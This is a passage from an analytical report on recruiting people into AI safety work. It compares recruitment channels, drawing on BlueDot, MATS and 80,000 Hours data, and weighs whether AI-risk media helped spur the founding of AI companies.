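One in 100,000 is a demanding rate. BlueDot Impact trained 3,500 people in all of 2024, and at the lower success rate, one film would have to supply more than two-fifths of that number. At one in a million, it would have to supply only 30 to 150 people, which seems quite possible.

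### Following an audience to a job

BlueDot's outcome figures start when someone gets an offer, MATS's when someone finishes a fellowship, and the job board's when someone finds a post. None of the figures above comes from following an audience from a first viewing to a job.

Tracking random viewers would be impractical. If one in 100,000 changed careers, a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 career changes on average, and YouTube doesn't tell producers who watched. It would be much easier to start with viewers who apply for a course or fellowship. BlueDot could record which applicants had seen the film and look them up two years later, as it did with the 2022 cohort. This would miss people who entered AI safety without applying to BlueDot, so the count would be a minimum.

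Such a study could be large enough to be useful. The film would need to produce 530 accepted applicants to match the cost per accepted applicant of BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements. If it did, and they fared as well as the 2022 cohort, about 160 would move into safety work within two years. BlueDot could compare the film's applicants with people who came through friends or advertisements. The first viewers saw the film in July 2025, so their two-year follow-up would be due in the second half of 2027.

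## Whether recruits from broad media do stronger or weaker work

If MATS had asked several hundred fellows how they first heard of AI risk, and mentors rated their research without knowing the answers, we could compare fellows who came through films, student groups and friends. Later publications would also be good evidence, as would hiring decisions by employers who didn't know how applicants had found the field. Blind assessment matters because many mentors have friends in the field's networks and might favour a fellow whom one of those friends sent.

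Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how well people work in AI safety based on whether they first encountered the field through broad media. MATS has most of the data needed for one, including mentor ratings and publication records for several cohorts, but its 31 analyses of how it selects fellows apparently don't compare them by how they first encountered the field. The best available evidence is one comparison of course applicants by source, some reports from employers and fellowships, and several tests of whether anyone can identify strong people in advance.

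### BlueDot's applicants by source

BlueDot Impact asked applicants to its March 2024 AI alignment course where they had heard of it. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports how people from some of these sources did. Staff ignored the source when choosing participants, unless an applicant mentioned it in the main answers. "Highly engaged" means a participant missed at most one session, and a dash means Jones gives no figure.

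| Source | Accepted | High-quality project | Highly engaged | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 63% | 30% | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 58% | 16% | – | – |
| Rational Animations | 15% | Some | 45% | 9% |
| LinkedIn advertisements | 14% | None | 33% | 33% |
| Whole course | – | – | 30% | 17% |

LessWrong and 80,000 Hours did best, and both sides of the debate can cite them as evidence. Although anyone can read either website, their readers have often gone looking for long texts on the subject, and some of the 80,000 Hours group had spoken to one of its advisers. Jones gives no results for the accepted participants who came through the EA community or a general recommendation, about two in five of the total. The figures therefore mostly compare one kind of media with another and can't show whether media or personal contact brings in better people.

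Jones suspects that applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours got in more often partly because they shared BlueDot's way of thinking about AI safety and had already considered how they could help. LessWrong users may also be used to doing small research projects and writing them up, which the course required. This familiarity is useful, but a newcomer can acquire it in a few months.

BlueDot rejected 85% of the applicants who came from Rational Animations, but those it accepted were more often highly engaged than participants from any other source. These results fit a channel that reaches a few strong people among many weaker ones. However, the engagement and drop-out percentages could come from a group of only 11 participants, five of whom were highly engaged and one of whom dropped out. If viewers were no more engaged than the rest of the course, a group of 11 would still do this well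 about one time in five.

None of the participants from LinkedIn produced a high-quality project or got a recommendation from their discussion leader. Jones says there were too few of them to analyse properly, and that early figures for the next round suggested at least ten times better results per dollar from LinkedIn. Poor results from an advertising campaign, like those that led 80,000 Hours to cut its marketing budget, may therefore be partly due to how the organisation ran it.

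### Picking strong people in advance

Targeted recruitment depends on recognising promising people early, and BlueDot's course offers a modest test of how well that works. Staff graded each application from "strong no" to "strong yes". They usually accepted people with the two highest grades, and they also accepted some graded "neutral". Jones then compared participants graded "strong yes" with the other participants.

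| Result on the course | Graded "strong yes" | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by their facilitator | 11% | 5% |
| Submitted a high-quality project | 14% | 12% |
| Highly engaged | 28% | 30% |

Only the difference in recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.04): chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. Across three independent comparisons, chance would produce at least one such gap about 12% of the time, so even this result is fairly weak. BlueDot's grades predicted little about how participants would do.

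This is probably partly because the measures depend on free time. Jones notes that many of the best participants hold senior posts, and some skipped the project because their jobs already involved similar work. Doctoral students submitted high-quality projects most often (27%) and postdoctoral researchers and professors least often (6%), but this is unlikely to mean that professors are worse at research than their students.

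The test also leaves out everyone BlueDot turned down. A grade can separate hopeless applications from good ones and still be a poor predictor of which good applicants will do best. But when Jones looked up a few rejected applicants, some appeared to be working in AI safety or trying seriously to get into it, and he thinks BlueDot probably should have accepted them.

MATS found much the same with more information about each person. In three cohorts, fellows' applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings, although MATS summarizes this as "at most" about 25%. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in, but barely correlated with mentors' ratings of those who did. As at BlueDot, this is partly because the people with the worst scores had mostly been filtered out before mentors could rate them.

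Connections to the field were hardly more informative. MATS's *Part B — 10.0 process & design questions* reports that in summer 2026, mentors were more likely to rank applicants who had a reference from an AI safety organisation. In an earlier cohort, according to MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, the 32 fellows with such a reference received an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the 54 without one. Once MATS took its reviewers' scores into account, the reference didn't improve the prediction of a fellow's rating.

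This is the closest thing to a test of whether people from the field's networks do better work, and it showed at most a small advantage. But a fellow who discovered the field through a film can also have such a reference. Dunja, for example, could have asked the mentor of her unpaid project for one.

### Engaged members and top candidates

In 2019, Moss found in EA Survey data that highly engaged respondents were more likely than others to have first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact or a local group. The pattern held in 2024, when 20% of highly engaged respondents and 16% of the rest had first heard of it from a personal contact.

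Respondents rate their own involvement in the movement, not their ability. Someone who has run meetups for ten years but never finished a research project could choose the highest level, while an excellent security engineer who has read two articles about effective altruism would choose a low one. People who first hear of the movement at a local group also have more chances to become involved, because they are already in a group.

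The link between where people first heard of EA and how engaged they are may partly reflect when they joined, since newer members tend to be less engaged. Moss reports that where people first heard of EA didn't significantly predict their engagement in a regression analysis. He thinks most routes brought in highly engaged people roughly in proportion to the total number they recruited, which counts against the fear that some routes bring in large numbers of half-hearted members.

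Moss noted that people who favour faster growth could take this result as a reason for more aggressive outreach, while those who prefer careful recruitment could answer that *Future Perfect*, the section of the news site Vox that covers EA topics, had introduced fewer than 1% of respondents. He also expected any route to bring in a smaller share of engaged people if organisations expanded it far enough.

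The employer survey by 80,000 Hours comes closer to measuring ability. Job board users made up about 20.8% of top candidates at the 45 organisations with usable answers. The number of weaker candidates from the board had risen since 2024, which 80,000 Hours describes as some dilution of quality. Employers' median satisfaction with the board stayed at 8 out of 10.

Supporters of broad outreach can say that employers still found good people among the weak applications and didn't seem to mind the extra reading. Advocates of targeted recruitment can say that a wider audience brought in worse applicants, as they would expect, and both may be right. But we can't tell from the 20.8% whether the board's users are better or worse than other applicants, because 80,000 Hours doesn't report what share of all applications they sent. If they sent 10%, they were about twice as likely as the average applicant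 to be a top candidate, but if they sent 40%, they were about half as likely.

The survey is also only indirect evidence about media, since people can reach the board from a film, a friend's message or a search engine. The employers presumably knew which candidates had come from the board, so their judgements weren't blind.

One hiring round suggests that insiders have little advantage in some jobs. The Centre for Effective Altruism received 85 applications for a software engineering post and found that traditional qualifications barely correlated with getting an offer. It had earlier found that participation in effective altruism was of limited use for predicting success. But a single post leads to very few offers, so only a strong relationship would have been visible.

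### Fellowships that advertised widely

The Existential Risk Alliance, a non-profit that ran a summer research fellowship covering AI, biosecurity, nuclear war and climate change, compared its applicants and fellows by source. It accepted 31 of 631 applicants, and each source's share of the fellows closely matched its share of the applications. This is the best evidence for the view that source makes no difference, but the numbers are small. We would expect about three fellows from a source with a tenth of the applications. If its applicants were only half as good as the others, it would supply one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most applicants had also come through personal connections or the EA community, so there were few outsiders to compare them with.

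MATS advertised its summer 2023 fellowship more broadly, with a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, and expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker. While applications were still open, it had not seen a large influx from these sources. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) reports that 461 people applied and 69 were accepted, and that one mentor accepted nobody because no applicant met their standard. Mentors rated their own enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 out of 10 or higher for 94% of the fellows. MATS had also increased its advertising to student groups at the same time, so neither the one mentor's rejection of every applicant nor the high ratings can be attributed to Miles's audience.

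According to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, applications have since grown from 878 for the seventh cohort to 2,210 for the tenth. From the sixth to the ninth cohort, mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10. Mentors have not yet rated the tenth cohort, which is the largest.

Supporters of broad outreach could take the steady ratings as a sign that growth did no harm, but sceptics could reply that having many more applicants to choose from should have raised the ratings, unless most of the newcomers were weak or MATS couldn't find the strong ones. Mentors may also judge fellows against others in the same cohort, which would keep the average flat even if everyone improved. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* compares the relative shape of the ratings rather than their raw levels, so the averages are weak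 evidence.

### The cost of sorting

A source with weaker applicants on average can still supply more exceptional researchers. Suppose a film brings a fellowship 2,000 applicants, 1% of whom would make exceptional researchers, while university groups bring 100, 10% of whom would. The film has supplied 20 exceptional researchers and the groups 10.

The fellowship then has to identify the exceptional applicants. Suppose it spends $50 reading each application and $5,000 on each place, and accepts 80% of the exceptional applicants and 10% of the others.

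| Invented figures | Film | University groups |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 100 |
| Exceptional applicants | 20 | 10 |
| Exceptional people accepted | 16 | 8 |
| Other people accepted | 198 | 9 |
| Cost of reading applications | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of places | $1,070,000 | $85,000 |
| Cost per exceptional person accepted | $73,000 | $11,000 |

The film still supplies twice as many exceptional people, but each costs more than six times as much, before counting the cost of the film or the groups. Most of the money goes on places for the 198 others. If a second test, a $100 trial task, removed eight in nine of the others and none of the exceptional people, only 22 of the film's 198 would remain, and the cost per exceptional person would fall to about $19,000 for the film and $6,000 for the groups. The groups can supply only ten exceptional people, however much is spent, so the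 film's applicants would then be worth sorting if another exceptional researcher is worth $19,000.

Experienced researchers' time may be the scarcest resource. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 95% of mentors would have had to take time from their own projects to supervise one more fellow. MATS therefore preferred to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one. It could afford coding tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors had to read every application to decide who should take a test.

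Applying also takes up applicants' time. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* estimates that most people need two to four hours to apply. At that acceptance rate, applicants together spend 57 to 114 hours for each place. The real figure can be higher. The Existential Risk Alliance asked people to spend no more than two hours on its form, but the 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average. The organisation still thought there might be a good case for attracting as many applicants as possible and filtering them afterwards.

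Automation has made the first sort of applications much less work. For summer 2026, MATS had a language model grade applications before any mentor read them. In 82% of random pairings of an applicant whom a mentor later ranked with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score. Among finalists, the figure was 68%. The scores seem good at removing weak applications, which a fellowship would need if a film sent it thousands of them. Mentors have not yet rated that cohort, so it is unknown whether the scores also predict good research.

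The poor record of selection weakens the case for both narrow and broad outreach. If MATS can explain at most a third of the variation in ratings, even with references and test results, a student organiser who meets someone at a freshers' fair is unlikely to know whether that person will do exceptional work. But unreliable selection also counts against a broad source, because more weak applicants get through. A narrow source is then the better choice if its applicants are much stronger on average.

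BlueDot's acceptance rates are the only published indication of how large that difference might be. Applicants from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours got in about four times as often as those from Rational Animations, less than the tenfold gap in the example. Jones suspects that BlueDot favoured people who already shared its outlook, so the fourfold gap may exaggerate the difference in ability. But the gap could be wider among exceptional researchers than among people good enough for an introductory course.

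## Newcomers since ChatGPT and how entry has changed

A film that attracts more applicants, however cheaply, helps the field only if someone can train and employ them. The best-known fellowships already reject more than 90% of applicants, which suggests that the field has plenty of interested people and too few places for them. Yet many organisations say they can't fill important posts.

### Applications before and after November 2022

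OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. 80,000 Hours has published the longest series on interest in these careers, covering 2020 to 2024. The second and last rows are calculated from its figures.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for careers advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Change on the year before | – | +141% | +158% | +40% | +19% |
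| Advising calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 1,820 | 3,212 | 4,317 | 5,210 | 5,498 |
| Clicks per vacancy | 81 | 69 | 100 | 150 | 175 |

Applications to 80,000 Hours kept rising after ChatGPT, but more slowly than before. The organization received 3,470 more applications in 2022 than in 2021, and 1,495 more in 2024 than in 2023. These figures don't support the idea that ChatGPT set off a sudden rush, but they are a poor measure of interest in AI because 80,000 Hours covered many causes until 2025 and spent heavily on advertising in 2023 and 2024.

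The 80,000 Hours job board gives better evidence on the balance between candidates and jobs. From 2022 to 2024, the number of vacancies rose by 27% while clicks on them more than doubled, so clicks per vacancy rose by three-quarters. Some of those vacancies were in global health or animal welfare, and some of the extra clicks may have come because 80,000 Hours had made the board easier to use.

80,000 Hours held fewer advising calls in 2024 than in 2023, although applications grew. It has raised its bar for accepting applicants, which cut calls by about 20%, and has begun offering calls to talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon. This suggests that it gets enough applications, but too few from the people it most wants to advise.

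MATS has a shorter record, but all its applicants are trying to enter AI safety or a neighbouring field. The acceptance rates for 2022 and 2025 come from a MATS team member's comment in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

| MATS round | Applicants | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | – | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | – | 4.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% |

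Between summer 2023 and summer 2026, the number of applicants grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year. Most of the fall in the acceptance rate came before summer 2025. The summer 2025 rate would be about 7% if it excluded unfinished applications, so the apparent rise in 2026 may mean nothing. Someone who follows these programmes thinks acceptance rates across the field have stayed roughly level for about two years because the programmes have grown too. Pivotal, another fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

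MATS was a new programme in 2022 and would probably have attracted more applicants each year even without ChatGPT. BlueDot Impact's published application counts are for different courses, so they can't be compared over time.

The next MATS round could give an early sign of whether alarming news brings in applicants. MATS (2026) took applications for its winter 2027 fellowship until 6 September, at the end of a summer of AI incidents and public warnings. A jump in applications would be hard to interpret, though, because MATS had also raised the monthly stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 and lengthened the fellowship from ten weeks to twelve. Either change could attract people who hadn't followed the news.

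### How many people work in the field

Stephen McAleese's *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) is the usual source for the size of the field. McAleese listed the organisations he could find, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff at each worked on AI safety.

| Full-time equivalents | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
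| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

These totals imply growth of about 40% a year, which is probably too high because the 2025 list seems more complete than the 2022 one. Of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list, 294 work for organisations founded in 2022 or earlier. Some of those organisations have certainly hired since, but it seems unlikely that they employed only 100 such people between them three years before. McAleese's fitted curve for technical staff, which uses the 2025 list throughout, rises by only 21% a year.

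Readers found both overcounting and undercounting in McAleese's estimate. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 staff counted there did relevant work. The technical list also has two entries for Apart Research, one with 10 staff and one with 40. An academic who works on technical safety replied that the larger error was leaving out people who, like the academic, do safety research without belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that he was really counting staff at such organisations. BlueDot Impact's estimate of "a few thousand people" in the field may be closer if the academic is right.

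The list is more reliable as a guide to where the jobs are. About two-fifths of the jobs listed are at organisations founded in 2023 or later, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. Many of the people who joined after ChatGPT therefore took jobs at organisations that did not exist before it.

### How people now arrive

Asya Bergal writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that before 2023, many more of the people doing useful safety work had come through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This is her impression, but as a grantmaker she sees many newcomers. If she is right, surveys of people in effective altruism are becoming a worse guide to how people enter AI safety.

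There is even less evidence that people now first learn about AI risk from news stories and everyday use of chatbots. This is plausible, since hundreds of millions of people have used chatbots and newspapers write about their dangers. But no survey discussed here asked newcomers whether they first took the risk seriously after a conversation with ChatGPT. For people who did, a film may come later and explain a worry they already have.

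There is better evidence that experienced professionals are trying to enter the field. Two people who study recruitment interviewed 18 of them, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, government and technology. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs. Five interviewees described public discussion of AI risk as reaching professionals far outside the existing community, at a time when governments, nonprofits and technology companies were cutting staff. Some of the new interest may therefore come from people who needed a new job anyway. Most of the interviewees had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews can't establish how common such people are.

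The growth of courses and fellowships is the best-documented change. BlueDot has more than 10,000 alumni. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships this year, and describes fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter the field. Programmes have also begun to build on one another. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. The share of new employees who entered through these programmes, rather than through a doctorate or an ordinary job application, remains undocumented.

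### Too few places or too few suitable people

Ryan Kidd of MATS writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications from would-be fellows are growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from would-be mentors by a factor of 2.2, while the number of working researchers is growing by a factor of only 1.25. If those rates held for three years, the number of fellowship applications per working researcher would triple. Kidd concludes that the field mainly lacks training programmes and people to found organisations. He runs a training programme, acknowledges the conflict of interest, and describes the essay as "hot takes" with less support than he would like.

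The figures for fellows and jobs support this. A field of 1,100 people growing by 21% to 40% a year adds roughly 230 to 440 posts annually. With 2,000 to 2,500 people leaving technical fellowships in 2026, there are roughly five to eleven fellows for each new post. Some fellows already have jobs, some go back to university, and others replace people who leave. But the usual claim that 80% of fellows stay in AI safety is hard to reconcile with these numbers, since 80% of 2,000 is 1,600 people, more than the whole field on McAleese's count. Either he missed most of the field, or the alumni of the average fellowship do much worse than MATS alumni.

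Organisations that match people to jobs have noticed the shortage of openings too. By mid-2025 the 80,000 Hours team that draws up lists of candidates for employers could produce 10 to 20 lists a week, and said its main constraint was the number of impactful roles. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* calls it an "employment marketplace failure" that skilled people can't find a role. As early as 2023, the founder of a new safety organisation guessed that there were twice as many people as places, counting those who could contribute within a month, and 20 times as many, counting those who could do so within six months with good mentoring.

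*Talent Constraints* finds that the field produces many young researchers but has too few experienced ones to supervise them. Employers respond by hiring only people who can work without supervision from the start. Several fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't be the only problem.

At MATS, people willing to supervise are less scarce than people it trusts to do so. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), a cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so adding fellows requires adding nearly as many mentors. Yet MATS accepted only 27% of those who offered to mentor in winter 2026, down from all of them in summer 2022. Many of those it turned away may have been too junior, or may have wanted to work on subjects it thought unimportant.

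The same puzzle appears in jobs outside research. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post running special projects. According to *Talent Constraints*, vacancies for generalists often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Employers want someone who has run things before and knows the field, but find that applicants usually meet only one of these requirements. A few managers in the recruitment interviews were more positive, and one regularly saw at least 20 people in a round who immediately looked qualified. Another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

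Some critics think employers cause part of this shortage. *Talent Constraints* says almost no candidates outside the AI safety and effective altruism communities have experience of building a field. A reader replied that environmental, labour and religious movements have employed such people for decades, and that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is over 130 years old. In the recruitment interviews, one senior applicant had gone through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Small organisations can reasonably fear a bad appointment, but anyone who thinks AI may become dangerous within a few years should also consider the harm of leaving a post empty for eight months.

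The value of AI risk media as a route into the field depends a good deal on which people the field lacks. A film can teach an experienced manager some of the AI safety knowledge that employers complain they can't find, but it can't give a student ten years of management experience. Another film that mainly reaches students would add to an already large number of applicants. A channel like Michaël Trazzi's, with most of its viewers over 35, is more likely to reach people the field lacks, provided that employers will consider them.

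Large donations could also change the balance. One reader of Bergal's essay expects them to come from people who have grown rich at Anthropic, and thinks good people and projects would then be scarce. But AI safety has only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, according to *Talent Constraints*, so the extra money might take a while to create jobs.

### Programmes built for researchers

In 2025 a graduate of Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university, argued on the EA Forum that the field trains too many researchers and too few people for other roles. The graduate had spent six months applying unsuccessfully for the next step, then about 30 hours asking people how the system worked. Of more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three seemed to be for people who didn't want to do research, and none of those accepted more than 2% of applicants. But in 2024, senior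 people in effective altruism ranked leadership, policy expertise and media work as the skills they most needed.

According to the graduate, this wastes people in several ways. Someone better than 94% of applicants at research won't get a research fellowship, even if they are better than 99% of them at dealing with governments. Newcomers also take the existing programmes as a sign of what the field values, so thousands apply for fellowships while very few write to an organisation and offer to do something else. Employers, in turn, treat a fellowship as proof of commitment. The graduate imagines a researcher who did MATS and was later promoted competing for a senior management job with a technology company manager who has an MBA and found AI safety in mid-career. The graduate expects the researcher to look more committed, even if the manager has given up evenings and income for the cause.

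An experienced hiring manager replied that they would choose the researcher, but for a different reason. In their view, a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager without technical training can't learn enough to decide which research matters. The bar for commitment, by contrast, was low. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed. They had once taught mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, and all of the staff dropped out. Someone in the discussion wrote that the exchange had changed their mind.

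The reply is convincing about people who direct research, but much less so about finance, events, communications or lobbying, where the work seldom depends on judging a technical result. The hiring manager also disputed the reading of the 2024 survey, because leadership and government expertise are different from management and communications, and because many programmes already exist for future policy staff. *Talent Constraints* counts 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, far more than three, although many train people for policy research.

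Another reply suggested that the imbalance exists because employers are reluctant to train beginners in operations, where a badly handled contract or payroll can damage an organisation. A beginner's weak research project, by comparison, wastes some of a mentor's time. Newcomers to operations therefore can't get the experience that employers ask for. A commenter new to effective altruism also blamed the outreach, which they found full of long web pages and difficult lectures. They thought people who work in media or government would respond better to something visual and entertaining.

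Programmes have changed since then. ML4Good planned two governance and strategy bootcamps for autumn 2026 alongside two technical ones. MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build the field, and moved from two fellowships a year to three. It is too early to know whether graduates of the new offerings find work more easily.

### Whether newcomers will be in time

In spring 2026, a reader of Bergal's essay guessed that half of the next year's newcomers would never catch up with AI systems at research. The same reader wanted to spend less on the early stages of recruitment, where books and films have most of their effect.

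Habryka rejected the premise, since he thinks research accounts for little of what safety workers achieve. He also doubted the claim about research, because the most capable newcomers use AI models to learn faster and don't need five years' experience to be useful. The reader answered that people who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors, because mentors gain nothing from working with them. The reader added that someone who only supervises AI agents and knows little about safety could soon lose even that job to another agent, but conceded that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

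When someone asked whether short timelines favour doing safety work over recruiting for it, Bergal replied that newcomers often do useful work within a year. She made a partial exception for programmes aimed at school pupils, though another commenter had seen pupils become useful in under a year too. Julian Hazell, who worked on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have ended up in the field regardless, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner.

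Both sides rely on what they have seen or expect. Employers' behaviour gives the pessimistic side some support: *Talent Constraints* reports that recent AI progress has shifted demand towards senior people, and forecasts that the need for juniors will keep falling. Bergal's year also starts when someone gets involved, which for many people is long after they first read or watch anything about AI risk. Marius Hobbhahn received *Superintelligence* seven years before he did any safety research, but he would look like one of Bergal's fast cases if counted from his first grant.

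The timing objection therefore applies more strongly to films than to fellowships. Dunja got a job a little over two years after seeing the *AI 2027* film. If she saw a similar film today and AI overtook human researchers at the end of 2028, she would finish her training at about the time her research stopped being needed. A security engineer who saw the same film and changed jobs within six months would have more than a year and a half of useful work left, and a civil servant who stayed in her post could act on it the next day.

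## Whether AI risk media also leads people to build more powerful AI

Some people may respond to a film about dangerous AI by working to make AI more powerful. To explain the danger, writers usually have to argue that AI will soon do almost anything a person can, and some readers find that exciting. Other readers take the danger seriously and decide that careful people should build the technology before careless ones do. A clearer warning might put off the first group but encourage the second.

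A Wait But Why essay led Ondrej Bajgar to machine learning and then IBM Watson, so he belonged to the first group for a while. If he had stayed at IBM, interviews with safety researchers would not have included him. Surveys of what drew people into AI safety also leave out readers who went to build AI and stayed there.

### The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

AI risk media could do harm even if it led only a few readers to build more powerful AI, because a few founders can speed up AI more than thousands of ordinary engineers. In February 2023 Sam Altman, a founder and the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI risk, had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding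 when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman may have been teasing. According to Smoking Robot, Yudkowsky had recently blamed Altman and his peers for the coming end of humanity, and the post was Altman's reply. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) also suggests Altman was trolling, since Yudkowsky had said OpenAI's creation made him cry.

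Other sources support the claim about DeepMind, so it doesn't depend on Altman's sincerity. The Indian news site DT Next reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the company's founders to Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist, who became its first major investor. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also says Yudkowsky had a part in that introduction. But an introduction is personal contact, so it is better evidence of the influence of networks than of media. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders, but says that Yudkowsky at first wanted to bring about superhuman AI sooner and came to fear it later. Some of his early influence may therefore have come from enthusiasm for AI rather than from warnings about it.

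The main evidence about OpenAI is Altman's account. Both news articles quote him, so they don't independently confirm his claim. He was there and should know what influenced him, but a post written seven years later can't show that he and his co-founders wouldn't have acted without Yudkowsky.

The link between AI risk media and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, is mostly inference. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS on The Cognitive Revolution, the host Nathan Labenz recalls that even strict safety advocates accepted the company because they thought safety researchers needed the most advanced models to study. That reason would appeal only to someone who already cared about safety, so AI risk writing probably played some part. But Labenz isn't one of Anthropic's founders, and he calls this account the company's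 "founding mythology".

Labenz and Kidd also disagree about why AI companies build advanced models, which affects how much to blame the writing. Kidd thinks the companies mainly want to make money, while Labenz thinks OpenAI sincerely believes in its mission to build AGI. If money is enough of a motive, somebody would have founded similar companies once AI became profitable, and the writing only made this happen sooner. But few investors saw any profit in AGI in 2010, so ideas probably mattered more then than now.

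### Whether the movement deserves credit too

Bergal replies that anyone who blames capacity-building for the companies must also credit it with the movement. Her reply depends on a judgement about time. She doubts that the companies sped up AI enough to lose the world many useful years, and she thinks that if AI had developed more slowly, people would have had less time to prepare once they noticed the risks.

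Kidd makes a similar argument about ChatGPT. He guesses that it might have come out a year or two later without some earlier work by safety researchers, but says the safety field was then too small to have done much with the extra time. He also thinks safety research only got going properly after ChatGPT, partly because researchers could finally study models capable enough to be interesting.

Oliver Habryka agrees with Bergal about how to count the effects but is less sure of the result. He finds it "pretty plausible" that capacity-building has done more harm than good if one counts the companies. But he also points to the movement's long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, which people now draw on when trying to work out what to do about AI. He thinks the value of that record may outweigh the harm from speeding up AI.

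The accounting argument is a fair judgment of the past, but it is less useful to a funder deciding what to support next. A funder can support essays that explain the risk without also introducing founders to investors. Habryka makes much the same distinction. He thinks some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind has achieved. As a rough test, he counts it against a programme if it mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or becoming more powerful themselves. He favours programmes that put people where their main incentive is to help others understand the situation accurately.

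The test is harder to apply to a film than to a fellowship because a film doesn't place people in roles, though its producer can choose what to link to. The *AI 2027* film's description links to an introductory safety course. The course seems to pass the test, but some of its graduates will later apply to AI companies.

Bergal's second argument is that capacity-building can speed up AI only a little, because so much money and interest now comes into the field from elsewhere. *AI safety undervalues founders* says that the leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold each year. Suppose they employ 10,000 people on capabilities work and double that number every year. An extra 500 recruits from AI risk media would then put their growth less than four weeks ahead.

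The best reason to think that a new film does less harm than an essay did in 2010 is that most viewers have already heard that AI is powerful and its makers are rich, but may not have heard a serious account of the danger. The film should therefore change their view of the danger more than their view of the opportunity. A commenter told MATS in 2023 to stop worrying about the problem altogether, because everyone already knew AI was the best field for money or status. MATS agreed that it was unlikely to add to the hype, but still wanted to keep out applicants who weren't motivated by the risks, because its fellowship gives people access to mentors at leading AI companies.

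### What MATS alumni do

In the discussion of Bergal's essay, Kidd says that eight MATS alumni work in safety jobs for every one in a capabilities job. MATS doesn't seem to have published the career data behind this figure, and its 2024 alumni survey gave a much more favourable figure.

In that survey, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on capabilities. MATS had first reported five people (7%), but corrected the figure because two of them had not finished the fellowship in the period the survey covered and another two had answered too late for the main analysis. Including the two late answers gives 3 out of 74 (4.1%). MATS considers that figure misleading because it leaves out other alumni who also answered late.

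| Source | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 survey, counting independent researchers | 56 | 1 | 56 to 1 |
| 2024 survey, without independent researchers | 35 | 1 | 35 to 1 |
| The same, with the two late answers | 35 | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| Kidd's career data | – | – | 8 to 1 |

Kidd's ratio is the least favourable of the four and probably the most reliable, since it seems to come from tracking careers rather than from replies. Someone who has left safety for a capabilities team may not want to tell a safety organisation about it. If many such people didn't reply, the two sources can both be right for the early cohorts. If 80% of the roughly 157 alumni worked in safety, a ratio of 8 to 1 would mean that about 16 worked in capabilities. About 13 of those would be among the 83 who hadn't replied, which is 16% of that group, compared with 4% of those who replied.

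If 80% of all 527 alumni work in safety, the same ratio implies that about 53 work on capabilities, or between five and six per main cohort. In 2023 MATS thought it very unlikely that it would produce even one to five such people per cohort. But cohorts have grown since then, and MATS was counting only people it had steered into capabilities work, while many of the 53 may have been heading there already.

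### Safety jobs at AI companies

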